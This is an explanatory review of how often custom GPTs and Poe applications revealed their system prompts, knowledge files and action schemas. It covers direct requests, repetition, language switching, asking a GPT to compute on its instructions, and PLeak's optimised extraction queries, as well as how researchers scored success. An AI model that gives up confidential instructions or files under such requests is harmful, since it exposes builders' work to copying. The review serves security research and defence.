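# How often custom GPTs and other prompt-built applications gave up their instructions and files

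## Applications built from a prompt, and how extraction is measured

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that someone has configured for one purpose, such as explaining jargon or helping parents with a child's mathematics homework. Its builder doesn't need to know how to program. Builders write instructions in ordinary language and can upload files for the application to consult. OpenAI launched custom GPTs in November 2023, and its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as their standard retirement date. Other platforms, such as Poe, host similar applications.

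Engineers call the builder's text a system prompt, although OpenAI's term is "instructions". The model receives it before the user's message, and the user does not normally see it. Many builders hoped to keep it secret. From the month of the launch, researchers tested whether it stayed secret, mostly by asking the applications for it.

### The parts of a custom GPT

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) divide a custom GPT into instructions, knowledge, capabilities, actions and conversation starters. Conversation starters are sample questions shown to every visitor on the opening screen, while the other four parts determine how the GPT behaves.

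A GPT's instructions set out what it should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid, and they apply to every conversation, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. Sometimes they are the whole application, as with the Dejargonizer, which Willison built soon after GPTs launched and which has no other program behind it. Willison (2023) printed its full instructions in *Exploring GPTs*. They are fewer than a hundred words long and tell the model to list the technical terms in a text that the user pastes in, explain each one, put the least obvious first, and offer to explain any new jargon in the explanations.

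Knowledge files are documents that the builder uploads, up to 20 at up to 512 MB each. OpenAI advises builders to use them for reference material, such as handbooks and guides, and to keep rules of behaviour in the instructions. According to Willison's reconstruction, OpenAI cuts the documents into short passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the passages closest to the user's question. The model then receives those passages and uses them to answer.

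Capabilities are built-in tools that the builder switches on or off: web search, image generation, an editor for longer documents, and Code Interpreter, which lets the model run code in an isolated workspace. The knowledge files are in the same workspace. Actions are calls to outside services. To let a GPT fetch the weather or file a support ticket, the builder supplies a schema, a structured description of the service that gives its address, the requests it accepts and the data each request needs.

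### One message through the system

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens when a user asks a GPT for a mind map. The GPT combines the user's message with the builder's instructions and sends both to OpenAI's servers. The core model determines from the text whether it can answer alone or needs an outside service. If it needs one, it uses the schema to select the appropriate call and converts the user's message into the structured data that the call requires. The outside server processes the call and returns a result, which OpenAI's system incorporates into the reply.

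Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, point out that anything a tool returns, and any passage retrieved from a knowledge file, enters the chat history, and the model uses all of it to generate its response. When the model answers a user, its context may therefore include the builder's instructions, several paragraphs from the builder's files and output from a third party's server.

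OpenAI states that builders cannot view the conversations users have with their GPTs, so a builder cannot check transcripts to find out whether the instructions have leaked.

### Why the model can repeat its instructions

Wei and colleagues put the arrangement in one line, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

r = f(p ⊕ q)

Here p is the system prompt, q is the user's query, f is the language model and r is the reply. The sign ⊕ means that the platform places one text after the other. The model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on all the text so far, including both the builder's prompt and the user's query. If the query makes a copy of p the most likely continuation, the model produces a copy of p.

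A model needs the instructions in its input to follow them, and it can repeat anything in its input, so extracting them doesn't require breaking into a server. A defensive statement, which tells the model not to reveal the instructions or files, is just more text inside p. It can make the model less likely, sometimes much less likely, to repeat the text it is meant to protect, but that text remains in the input.

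Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, examined how models copy their prompts internally. These models use attention, which gives each earlier token a weight in the choice of the next one. In three successful extractions, the researchers found units of the model that linked each token of the prompt to the following token of the copy. In three failed extractions, those links were close to zero outside the first two layers. Six cases are a small sample, but the finding fits another result in the same paper, that models most readily leaked the prompts whose wording was most predictable to them.

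Marking where the builder's text ends and the user's begins is not enough to keep the builder's text secret. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama-2 chat models. These named models all separate the system prompt from the query, but the researchers still extracted most of their prompts. The markers let a model tell the two texts apart, but the model must also have learned to treat the builder's text as confidential.

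In a custom GPT, p begins with a standard preamble that OpenAI placed before every builder's instructions. The Decoder's *This is how OpenAI prompts its own custom ChatGPTs* printed the text in November 2023, after the developer Dustin Miller had extracted it. The opening sentence tells the model that it is a "GPT", a version of ChatGPT customised for a specific use. The GPT's name follows, then a line introducing the builder's instructions. Wu and colleagues attribute the opening sentence to the GPT Builder, the chat assistant that drafts instructions for people who would rather not write their own. That seems to be a mistake, because the instructions that the assistant drafted for Willison, which he published, begin quite differently. This matters for measurement because several testers counted an extraction as successful when the opening sentence appeared, even though OpenAI wrote that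 sentence, it is identical in every GPT, and it has been public since the first month.

### What a builder can lose

Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompt is the most significant component of many products built on a language model, since the underlying model is available to anyone and a person with the prompt can essentially reproduce the product. Ogundoyin and colleagues name cloning as a direct consequence of leaked instructions. Money was potentially at stake too. The Decoder reported at the launch that the most successful GPTs would get a share of ChatGPT's revenue.

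How much a leak harms a builder depends on where the application's value lies. The Dejargonizer is just a hundred-word prompt, so anyone who has the prompt can reproduce it. A GPT that calls the builder's own database through an action is harder to copy, because its instructions can at most describe the database, which stays on the builder's machines. Some builders lose nothing from a leak. Willison told his readers to assume that their prompts would leak and to publish them. He thought talk of revenue sharing wrongly suggested that a platform could protect prompts.

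Studies of leakage report three different outcomes, and a high figure for one is weak evidence about the others. In the easiest outcome to bring about, the application recites its instructions in the chat. This requires only a text reply, and every custom GPT that has instructions is exposed to it.

An application may also show the contents of its knowledge files in the chat. Builders upload these files for the application to quote from, so it is hard to separate a leak from ordinary use. A user who asks a cookery GPT for a recipe gets part of the cookery file. The builder has reason to complain when a persistent user collects enough passages to piece the document together. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes a file's title, its contents and the original file as particularly sensitive, and ranks the file's type, size and ID and the number of files as less sensitive.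 A list of titles shows an outsider what the builder has uploaded without giving access to the files themselves.

The user can also download the original file, including its layout and pictures. A text reply cannot deliver the file itself, so the platform has to. Code Interpreter made this possible because its workspace holds the knowledge files and it can offer files to the user. Whether a download succeeds therefore depends partly on access controls on OpenAI's servers, an ordinary web security matter, while reciting the contents depends on what the model will say.

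### The extraction rate

The usual summary of such a test is an extraction rate:

extraction rate = applications that revealed the target material ÷ applications tested

Liang and colleagues call the same quantity the "uncovered rate", but they count prompts instead of applications. The numerator and denominator both depend on the tester's decisions, and four of these decisions can each change the result substantially.

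The studies chose their samples differently. Wei and colleagues sorted a list of 100,000 GPTs into three groups by use (over 1,000 conversations, 100 to 1,000, and under 100) and drew 10,000 at random from across the groups. Ogundoyin and colleagues drew a random 5% of a catalogue of the GPT Store, OpenAI's public directory, and tested the 14,904 that were still available. Wu and colleagues took only the GPTs at the top of the store's rankings. A random sample describes the store as a whole, which can differ from the top-ranked GPTs that a visitor is most likely to come across. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that less popular GPTs were generally more vulnerable, and that in some categories 95% to 100% of the least popular ones leaked their instructions.

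The number of attempts matters at least as much. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the user sends it again. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a single request succeeds 60% of the time, independently each time. The chance that it fails three times running is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so a tester who allows three attempts records a success with probability

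1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

Making ten attempts instead of one raises the reported extraction rate from 60% to 99.99%, even though the applications are no more likely to leak on any given attempt.

That result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If instead 60% of applications always reveal their instructions and 40% never do, because their builders wrote defensive statements that work, the rate is 60% whether an attacker tries once or ten times. Real applications presumably fall somewhere between, so a ten-attempt rate can't be calculated from a one-attempt rate alone. Changing the type of request between attempts helps an attacker more than repetition does, since a defence that stops a blunt demand may miss a disguised one. For example, a basic request extracted the instructions of 80.2% of the top-ranked GPTs that Wu and colleagues tested. The most effective of twelve further techniques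 then worked on 84.2% of the rest, bringing the total to about 97% of the sample.

Procedures vary accordingly. Wei and colleagues made up to ten attempts with one class of request before moving to a subtler one. Ogundoyin and colleagues used a predefined request and scored each GPT 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues sent up to 105 requests per prompt but counted only the reply that a program chose as its best guess, which is stricter than counting a success if any of the 105 had worked.

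What counts as success is the choice that readers most easily overlook. Zhang and colleagues scored the same extractions by two rules. Under the exact rule, every sentence of the true prompt had to appear word for word in the guess. Under the approximate rule, at least 90% of the prompt's tokens had to turn up in the right order, though not necessarily side by side. The percentages are averages over three collections of prompts:

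| Model | Exact rule | Approximate rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

For GPT-3.5, the approximate rule nearly doubles the rate. It also reverses the order of the two models, so which one leaks more depends on the rule used. The approximate rule is probably closer to what a builder cares about, since a stray capital letter or line break is enough to fail the exact rule.

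Word overlap can also mislead in the other direction, by scoring a wrong extraction above a right one. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction telling an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. They scored two supposed extractions of it on ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared word order that runs from 0 to 100. A version telling the agent to refuse all three tasks scored 84. A version that described the task correctly in different words, and would be more useful to someone copying the application, scored about 27.

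For this reason Li and colleagues test fidelity, how similar the two texts are, separately from functionality, how similarly the model behaves under each. Liang and colleagues distinguish exact copies, fragments of a given number of consecutive tokens, near-copies above a chosen similarity, and prompts that perform the original's task about equally well whatever their wording. Wei and colleagues checked whether each reply contained OpenAI's fixed opening sentence. This check is quick and works on 10,000 GPTs, but it shows only that a GPT began to output its instructions, not that it output all of them. When they compared repeated extractions from the better-defended GPTs, they found that some had output their instructions without the defensive statements.

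All of these comparisons, except the check for the opening sentence, require the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues had it because they put the prompts into the models themselves. Outsiders testing somebody else's GPT don't, and Shen and colleagues left instructions out of their study of leaks, saying that no ground truth exists for them. The original matters because a model asked for its instructions can make up a plausible set.

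When testers can't compare an extraction with the original instructions, they usually extract the instructions several times with different requests and check whether the results agree, reasoning that a model inventing text would invent something different each time. This works fairly well where it can be checked. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to judge from this agreement whether an extraction was genuine, and for all but one of the models whose results they plotted, more than 90% of the extractions it accepted were genuine. But consistent extractions can still be incomplete. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, count an extraction as successful when its consistency score, the average agreement between repeated attempts, reaches 0.7, and a model that omitted the same paragraph every time would still score well. They could check one prompt, from Anthropic's programming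 tool Claude Code, against a text recovered from the published software, and the two were close in meaning (a similarity of 0.94) though not in wording. Testers can also build a shadow copy from the extracted instructions and see whether it behaves like the original, which tests function but not wording.

Extraction is easier to check for knowledge files, because the platform's own data traffic contained the true file names. Shen and colleagues compared these with the file lists that GPTs gave in the chat when asked. The accuracy of the names was 0.842 with Code Interpreter switched on and 0.654 without it. Some GPTs listed only part of their files, and others named files that did not exist. Earlier studies had generally treated a file name in the reply as proof of a leak.

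## The first leaks and the first count, 2022 to December 2023

### Prompt leaking before custom GPTs

A year before anyone could build a custom GPT, researchers were measuring how often applications revealed their prompts. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, called this prompt leaking and distinguished it from goal hijacking, in which a user gets an application to abandon its task and output text the user chose. They tested 35 sample prompts from OpenAI's website on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. A direct request to print the prompt succeeded 2.9% of the time. A request framed as a spelling check succeeded 12.1% of the time, and a slight rewording raised that to 23.6%.

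These rates are low by later standards, probably in part because GPT-3 was not very good at following instructions of any kind. In the goal-hijacking tests, the smallest version of the model output the attacker's text 13.8% of the time and the most capable version 58.6%. Zhang and colleagues found a weak relation between capability and leaking in their 11 later models. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of prompts it leaked was 0.28.

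Zhang and colleagues released their study in July 2023, four months before custom GPTs launched, and later revised it. The prompts in the study that most resemble a custom GPT's instructions come from a public list of 153 role descriptions, such as one that tells a model to act as a food critic. GPT-4, which powered custom GPTs at launch, leaked 94.1% of these by the approximate rule. Extracting one prompt cost less than a dollar.

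None of those prompts had any protection, so the researchers also tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared five consecutive tokens with the prompt. The filter cut the success rate of the original requests to zero on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers then asked three other models to disguise their output in a way a reader could undo. Alpaca-7B, a small model, leaked almost nothing, but Llama-2-chat-70B still leaked 68% to 80% of its prompts, depending on the collection. Such a filter therefore helps less as models get better at following instructions. Builders of custom GPTs couldn't have added one, because OpenAI controlled everything between the model and the user. Zhang and colleagues concluded that "prompts are not secrets", and Zheng and colleagues still held in January 2026 that current technology cannot keep a prompt secret.

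Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tested commercial products, which are harder targets than a bare model. They first tried known techniques on ten applications, with partial success on two. Most of the obstacles were not deliberate defences. Some applications passed the user's text to the model as data to analyse rather than a question to answer. Others enforced a fixed format, or ran through several steps and timed out before showing a result.

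The researchers then built a tool that infers what an application does, writes a suitable request and revises it based on the replies. The tool got 31 of 36 applications to carry out at least one of five unauthorised tasks. The researchers' summary reports this as an 86.1% success rate for stealing the prompt "and/or" using the application's computing power for free. Only 13 applications leaked their prompts. The researchers marked prompt theft as not applicable to the other 18 vulnerable applications, explaining that some applications have no conventional prompt to steal. The 13 leaks therefore represent 100% of the vulnerable applications to which prompt theft applied, 42% of all 31 vulnerable applications and 36% of all 36 tested.

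One of the 13 was Writesonic, a writing assistant with over 200,000 active users. Its leaked prompt instructed the assistant to favour the company and to present its products as the best choice whenever a user asked for a comparison. Liu and colleagues built a copy from the prompt and reported that its answers were strikingly similar to the original's. This is weak evidence that the copy worked, because the only test question they quote is about the capital of the United States, which almost any chatbot would answer the same way. The evidence for the leak itself is much stronger, because Writesonic's developers confirmed it.

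A custom GPT lacks the accidental obstacles that stopped most of the first attempts on the ten applications. Its users can type anything into an ordinary chat and see the model's full reply.

### The launch and the first reports

OpenAI announced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023 in *Introducing GPTs* (2023). The company invited people to share their expertise by building GPTs with instructions and "extra knowledge", and promised a store later that month, with payments to builders after that. The privacy section deals mainly with users' data, such as a user's right to decide whether a GPT sends it to an outside service. OpenAI did not promise there to keep a builder's instructions or files secret.

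Four days later, users were downloading builders' files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023), a GPT would name its files and offer them for download if a user asked. One exposed file was a spreadsheet of salaries at technology companies, which the salary-comparison site Levels.fyi had uploaded so that its GPT could draw charts. The Decoder got the same result on its own GPT with one download request. By 14 November, OpenAI was warning builders who uploaded files that conversations might include the contents and that users could download the files when Code Interpreter was on. OpenAI had not told The Decoder whether it considered the downloads a fault.

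Instructions leaked just as easily. Tech.co, a technology news site, reported that one user had obtained the full instructions of GPTs by asking for the exact text, and that some GPTs revealed their instructions even though their builders had forbidden it under any circumstances. Caitlin Hathaway, a search-engine optimisation specialist who had built a GPT to analyse reviews, learned that someone had read its instructions only when that person warned her. When Hathaway examined some high-ranking GPTs, she found that many had no knowledge files and only a couple of sentences of instructions, so a leak from one of these would have revealed very little.

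OpenAI's own instructions leaked too. A week after the launch, Willison got the GPT Builder assistant to print what appeared to be its complete prompt with only two requests. He wrote that the recipes then circulating on Twitter for protecting prompts were "doomed to fail". As a user, he did not want to use a GPT whose prompt he couldn't read, since a stranger could have put anything in it, and he asked OpenAI to let users view a GPT's instructions by default.

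These reports showed that extraction was possible without technical skill. They couldn't show how common it was, because people who post screenshots usually post their successes.

### When the GPT Store opened

OpenAI began opening the GPT Store to paying subscribers on 10 January 2024, two months after it announced GPTs, although some papers on custom GPTs are worded as if the store opened in November 2023. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI wrote that the rollout was starting "today" and that users had already made more than 3 million GPTs. Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI launches custom GPT store* reproduces OpenAI's social-media post with the date. Mah (2024), in *OpenAI Launches GPT Store*, presumed that the store was delayed by the upheaval at OpenAI in November, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within about a week.

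*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic count of leaks. The researchers took the GPTs by outside builders from AllGPTs, an independent online directory. They also describe their sample as "available on the OpenAI store", but the store had not opened when the paper's first version appeared in November 2023. Their figures therefore describe GPTs that were listed in the directory and public within weeks of the launch of custom GPTs, when most of these builders had had little time to learn that instructions leak.

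### The test of 216 custom GPTs

Yu and colleagues tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by others. They first queried OpenAI's programming interface, which returned more about each GPT than the ChatGPT website displayed, including the names and sizes of the knowledge files and the definitions (schemas) of the actions. OpenAI's server sent this information directly, so no one had to persuade a model to reveal it. An action definition helps someone copy a GPT because it shows how the builder connected the GPT to the outside service. The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and by the time of their revised version, direct queries no longer returned this information.

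InfoQ (2024) reported that the security company Adversa AI also got GPTs to reveal their prompts, the names of the external APIs they used and the contents of uploaded documents, and that OpenAI said it had patched these flaws.

Yu and colleagues then asked each GPT for its instructions and for any files found in the first step. They varied the request according to whether Code Interpreter was on, and they could ask for a particular file because they already knew the file names. They made up to three attempts on each GPT. They counted an attempt as a success if it obtained the "desired information", a loose criterion. When a GPT recited only OpenAI's standard preamble, however, they considered the reply useless and tried again. In this respect their test was stricter than later ones that accepted the preamble's opening sentence as proof of a leak.

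All 120 GPTs with Code Interpreter leaked their instructions, as did 90 of the 96 without it, for a total of 210 out of 216 (97.2%). The researchers also obtained files from all 24 GPTs they tested for file leakage, 14 with Code Interpreter and 10 without.

All six failures were on GPTs without Code Interpreter. If the six had been spread at random among the 216, all of them would have lacked the tool only about 0.7% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But switching Code Interpreter off may not have protected them, because the builders chose the setting themselves, and a builder who leaves out an unneeded tool may also write more careful instructions.

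Yu and colleagues print two of the refusals. One GPT answered only "Error". Another asked for a valid description of a social media post, as though the request were a malformed input for its usual task. The researchers thought defensive statements might explain the failures, but they also extracted instructions and files from GPTs that had explicit orders not to share them. They don't report how many of the 216 GPTs had such orders, so we can't tell from their count how much the orders helped.

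The researchers counted two different outcomes as success in extracting files. In their example with Code Interpreter on, a GPT converted its file to another format and supplied a download link. In their example with it off, a GPT offered to show the first 50 lines because the file was too long. Both outcomes count equally towards the 24, although only the download gives away the whole document.

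### What the denominators support

Yu and colleagues report success rates of 97.2% for instructions and 100% for files. The file rate is less precise because it comes from only 24 GPTs, a ninth as many as the instruction rate. A confidence interval shows this difference by giving the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample's result. The Wilson interval suits rates close to 100%, where the simplest textbook formula breaks down. For 24 successes out of 24, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

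If p is the observed rate, n the number of GPTs tested and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When every GPT leaks, p equals 1 and the lower limit shrinks to n ÷ (n + z²). For the files this is 24 ÷ (24 + 3.84), or 86.2%. The other intervals follow in the same way:

| Material | Code Interpreter | Leaked | Observed rate | 95% interval |
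|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | off | 90 of 96 | 93.8% | 87.0% to 97.1% |
| Instructions | on | 120 of 120 | 100% | 96.9% to 100% |
| Instructions | either | 210 of 216 | 97.2% | 94.1% to 98.7% |
| Files | off | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Files | on | 14 of 14 | 100% | 78.5% to 100% |
| Files | either | 24 of 24 | 100% | 86.2% to 100% |

The quoted 100% for files is therefore weaker evidence than the figure for instructions. If the true rate were 86.2%, meaning about one GPT in seven would keep its files through three attempts, there would still be about a 3% chance of 24 successes in a row. The figure for instructions is less uncertain, since even the lower end of its interval means that 94 in 100 such GPTs leaked them.

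The intervals account only for random sampling error. They treat the 216 GPTs as a random sample of a larger group, but the sample was at best partly random, because the researchers deliberately included the 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and drew the rest from one directory. The intervals also don't account for the effect of OpenAI closing the interface that had supplied the file names. After that, an outsider would have had to get the names from the GPT itself, which The Decoder's report suggests was easy in November 2023. Later studies tested for file leaks in much larger samples and found lower rates.

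### Four experts against a defensive statement

After the six failures, Yu and colleagues tested how well a good defensive statement would hold up against someone who kept trying. They took a popular one from a Twitter thread that had over 588,000 views when they wrote their paper. It told the model never to write out its exact instructions and gave it a flippant refusal to use instead. The researchers set up four GPTs. Two had the statement in front of the instructions of OpenAI's image-making GPT, one with Code Interpreter and one without. The other two held the same text as an uploaded file, with a similar statement forbidding the GPT to share the file.

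Four of the paper's authors, all experienced in getting round the restrictions on language models, then attacked each GPT with up to ten requests. They knew the file's name and whether Code Interpreter was on. The numbers in the table show which attempt succeeded:

| Expert | Instructions, Code Interpreter off | Instructions, Code Interpreter on | File, Code Interpreter off | File, Code Interpreter on |
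|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | 7th | 4th | 3rd |
| 2 | 9th | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| 3 | failed | 5th | 8th | 4th |
| 4 | failed | 9th | 6th | 5th |

In the main text of the revised version, Yu and colleagues write that experts bypassed the defensive statements "in all the cases within 10 trials", but their table shows leaks in only 13 of the 16 trials. When Code Interpreter was off, three of the four experts never got the instructions, and the fourth succeeded only on the ninth attempt. The summary would be true if it meant that each of the four GPTs leaked to at least one expert, but a reader who sees only the main text will take it to mean that the defence never worked. The appendix describes the three failures correctly.

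Those failures are some of the best early evidence that a defensive statement could help. With Code Interpreter off, simple requests had extracted the instructions of 94% of the GPTs in the main test within three attempts, while three experts with ten attempts each failed to get past this statement. The sample is tiny, though, and all four experts attacked the same text behind the same statement, so the result may not hold for other wordings. An attacker outside the experiment could also have made more than ten attempts.

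All four experts obtained the file whether Code Interpreter was on or off, though switching it off raised the average number of attempts from 3.25 to 4.75. Yu and colleagues conclude that disabling the tool "significantly enhances security" for both instructions and files. Their trial supports this for instructions, but for files it shows at most a short delay, which could be chance with only four people in each condition. They also advise builders not to upload confidential files or put confidential information in the instructions, which follows more directly from their findings.

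Most of the requests that worked asked for something the protective statements did not explicitly forbid. Where Code Interpreter was on, for example, some experts asked the GPT to perform a calculation on its instructions. The statement protecting the file forbade handing over the file but not revealing the instructions. When experts asked for the instructions, the GPT sometimes treated the file as part of them and printed the file's contents.

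## Surveys of the GPT Store and Poe in early 2024

The 216 custom GPTs that Yu and colleagues tested were a tiny share of those people were building. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 10 February 2024 one unofficial directory, GPTStore.AI, listed more than 92,000 GPTs by 26,000 builders and was growing by about 1,060 GPTs a day. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues are a different team from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, who ran the earlier laboratory tests. They then tried to extract the instructions, files and action details of the directory's 10,000 most popular GPTs.

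The researchers recorded all of GPTStore.AI every three days from December 2023 and took daily snapshots of OpenAI's own store. The first version of their paper covers two months and these two stores. Later revisions cover five months and then ten, and add a third store. OpenAI's store displayed only the top 12 GPTs in each of seven categories, too few to supply a sample of this size. The results therefore describe the popular end of one outside directory. If less popular GPTs leak more, as Ogundoyin and colleagues later found, the rate for all public GPTs was probably somewhat higher.

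### Three rounds of requests

By February 2024, 7,706 of the 10,000 GPTs were still public. An automated tool sent each of these a plain request for its instructions. When a GPT refused, the tool sent the same request again, in case the refusal had been a matter of chance. In a third round it switched languages and asked how to design a GPT that did the same job. The percentages in the third column refer only to the GPTs that were still holding out at the start of each round:

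| Round | GPTs asked | New leaks | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7,706 | 6,733 (87.4%) | 87.4% |
| Same request again | 973 | 148 (15.2%) | 89.3% |
| Other languages | 825 | 39 (4.7%) | 89.8% |

This is the source of the often-repeated figure that nearly 90% of custom GPTs gave up their instructions. Almost all of those GPTs did so on the first request.

The second round also shows how much repetition helps an attacker. If every GPT had leaked with the same 87.4% probability each time, independently, two attempts would have brought the total to

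1 − 0.126² = 98.4%

The actual total was 89.3%. Most of the GPTs that refused once refused again, so whether a GPT leaked depended much more on the GPT than on chance. Sending the same request ten times would probably have added little to the total.

Better requests might have worked on many more GPTs. The 786 that resisted all three rounds had faced only two kinds of request, and the researchers acknowledge that requests tailored to each GPT might have succeeded. Wu and colleagues later used twelve further techniques and succeeded with most of the GPTs that had resisted their basic request. The 89.8% is best read as the success rate of someone making almost no effort.

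### How the researchers judged success

The team did not have the actual instructions for any of these GPTs, so they checked the extracted ones indirectly. They picked three GPTs at random, built a copy of each from its extracted instructions, and asked the copy and the original the same two questions. They then scored how similar the wording of the answers was, giving rare words more weight, with 1 meaning the same words in the same proportions. For comparison, they also questioned another GPT with a similar name and purpose.

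When asked what the GPT could do, the copies scored 0.82 to 0.87 against the originals, and the similar GPTs scored 0.17 to 0.42. When given the extraction request itself, the copies scored 0.98 to 1 and the similar GPTs 0.12 to 0.35.

The second result is the weaker evidence, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rely on it most. A copy built from the extracted text will return that text when asked for its instructions, so a near-perfect score shows only that the original GPT gave the same answer twice. That consistency makes it unlikely that the GPT invented the text, but it doesn't show that the instructions were complete. The question about what the GPT does is a fairer test, although part of the instructions would often be enough to answer it. Three GPTs are also very few to represent 6,920.

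In the third round, a model asked how to design an equivalent GPT may draft new instructions instead of repeating its own. Leaving out all 39 successes from that round lowers the overall rate only to 89.3%.

The researchers kept testing the 500 most popular GPTs every week until August 2024, and found signs that builders were borrowing each other's defences. On 24 April, 14 GPTs answered the request with the same short string, which resembled the start of OpenAI's standard preamble but contained none of the builder's own text. Four others all replied "Sorry, bro! Not possible." The team reasonably inferred from the identical answers that these GPTs had similar protective text, and counted them as failed extractions. A program that only looked for text like OpenAI's opening words could have counted the 14 decoys as leaks.

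### Links to files that did not download

About a third of the GPTs (2,638) had knowledge files. The tool sent each one a single prompt requesting a list of its files with download links. It got names and links from 2,322 (88.0%), but file contents from only 335 (12.7%).

Most of these failures came after the model had complied. The GPTs produced links as readily as they recited their instructions, but about six in seven of the links did not give the researchers a usable file. The researchers could not see how OpenAI's servers handled the downloads and attributed the failures to "various unknown reasons". In a footnote, they date OpenAI's warning about downloads through Code Interpreter to 28 January, though The Decoder had reported a similar one in mid-November. Some of the links probably failed because a GPT without Code Interpreter has no workspace to serve a file from, so a link it writes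 is only text. This is a guess, because the paper does not break down the failures by that setting.

Zhang's team used a stricter test than Yu and colleagues, who got files from all 24 GPTs they tried in November, so the low figure doesn't show that files had become much safer since then. Zhang's team asked once and needed a working download, while Yu's team allowed three attempts and accepted file text shown in the chat. The 88% for file names is also uncertain because the researchers don't describe checking the names against a true list, and Shen and colleagues later found that GPTs sometimes name files that don't exist.

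Only 202 GPTs used actions, and 81 of them (40.1%) revealed details such as the address of the outside service and the data it takes as input. The address alone seldom gave access to the service's data, because the services usually required a key or login. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore advise builders to keep valuable data behind an outside service and put only unimportant text in the instructions. They also suggest that OpenAI could add a protective layer that doesn't depend on each builder's precautions.

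### Poe and the prompts that builders chose to hide

OpenAI hid every builder's instructions from users, so an outsider could not tell which builders cared about secrecy. Poe, a platform owned by Quora, lets builders choose whether to make their prompts public. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that 3,945 of 7,165 Poe applications (55%) had hidden prompts.

The other 45% had published their prompts, so extracting one reveals nothing the builder had kept private. Some builders of custom GPTs presumably didn't mind sharing their prompts either, so a 90% extraction rate does not mean that 90% of builders had wanted to keep what was extracted secret.

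PLeak is also the name of the program that the researchers wrote to find extraction requests automatically. People had until then mostly written such requests by hand and kept the ones that worked. PLeak turns the job into an optimisation problem. In the notation used earlier, with p for the prompt and q for the user's query, the program looks for the single query that makes

average over known prompts p of log P(p | p ⊕ q)

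as large as possible. P(p | p ⊕ q) is the probability that a model which has received the prompt followed by the query will reply with the prompt. Taking the average over many prompts favours a query that works on applications in general, including ones the attacker has never seen.

An attacker can't calculate that probability for an application on Poe, where only the replies are visible. The researchers therefore ran the search on a substitute, a freely available model on their own computers, using prompts they already had. This let them compute how replacing one word of the query would change the probability. The program uses this to pick promising replacements, keeps the best versions of the query and repeats the process.

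Long prompts make this difficult because a poor query has practically no chance of producing several hundred tokens in the right order, so the search has almost nothing to improve at the start. Hui and colleagues therefore aimed first at only the opening few tokens of each sample prompt. Once the query could produce those, the program lengthened the target step by step until it covered the whole prompt.

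A query that works on the stand-in need not work on the model behind a real application. The researchers tested this on 50 applications on Poe. The queries they used there were mostly readable English, and some asked for the instructions in slightly altered form, which helps against a filter that blocks exact copies. The program then reconstructed the prompt from the replies. The researchers counted a success only when the reconstruction matched the original exactly:

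| Kind of request | One query | Four queries |
|---|---|---|
| Found by PLeak | 42% (21 of 50) | 68% (34 of 50) |
| Written by hand | 2% (1 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |

Fifty applications are enough to establish the difference between the optimised and handwritten queries. With four queries, the 95% Wilson intervals are 54% to 79% for the optimised queries and 11% to 33% for the handwritten ones, with no overlap. The optimised queries also did better with one attempt than the handwritten ones did with four.

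All 50 applications had public prompts, because an exact-match test needs the original prompt and outsiders can see it only if the builder has published it. The researchers tested the confidential setting only on an application of their own. The 68% is therefore PLeak's recovery rate for published prompts, not hidden ones.

There is still good reason to expect hidden prompts to leak. Hiding a prompt on Poe removes it from the application's public page, but the model receives the same text, so the setting alone should not change the model's answers. However, builders who hide their prompts may be more likely to add defensive statements to them. A fair test of the setting would run the same requests against a large number of applications twice, first with the prompts public and then with them hidden.

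### Plain requests and optimised ones

A blunt request got the instructions of 87% of popular custom GPTs at the first attempt. On Poe, a purpose-built search program had a 42% success rate with one query, while handwritten requests had a 2% success rate. This difference does not show that Poe protected prompts much better than OpenAI did.

The surveys differ mainly in what they counted as a successful extraction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues could not compare their extractions with the originals, so a reply that left out or reworded a sentence could still count. On Poe, Hui and colleagues counted an extraction as a failure if even one character differed. Many of the differences they list between original and reconstructed prompts are tiny, and in some cases the reconstruction only corrected the builder's grammar. In laboratory tests by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, requiring an exact match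 also nearly halved the success rate for GPT-3.5 by itself.

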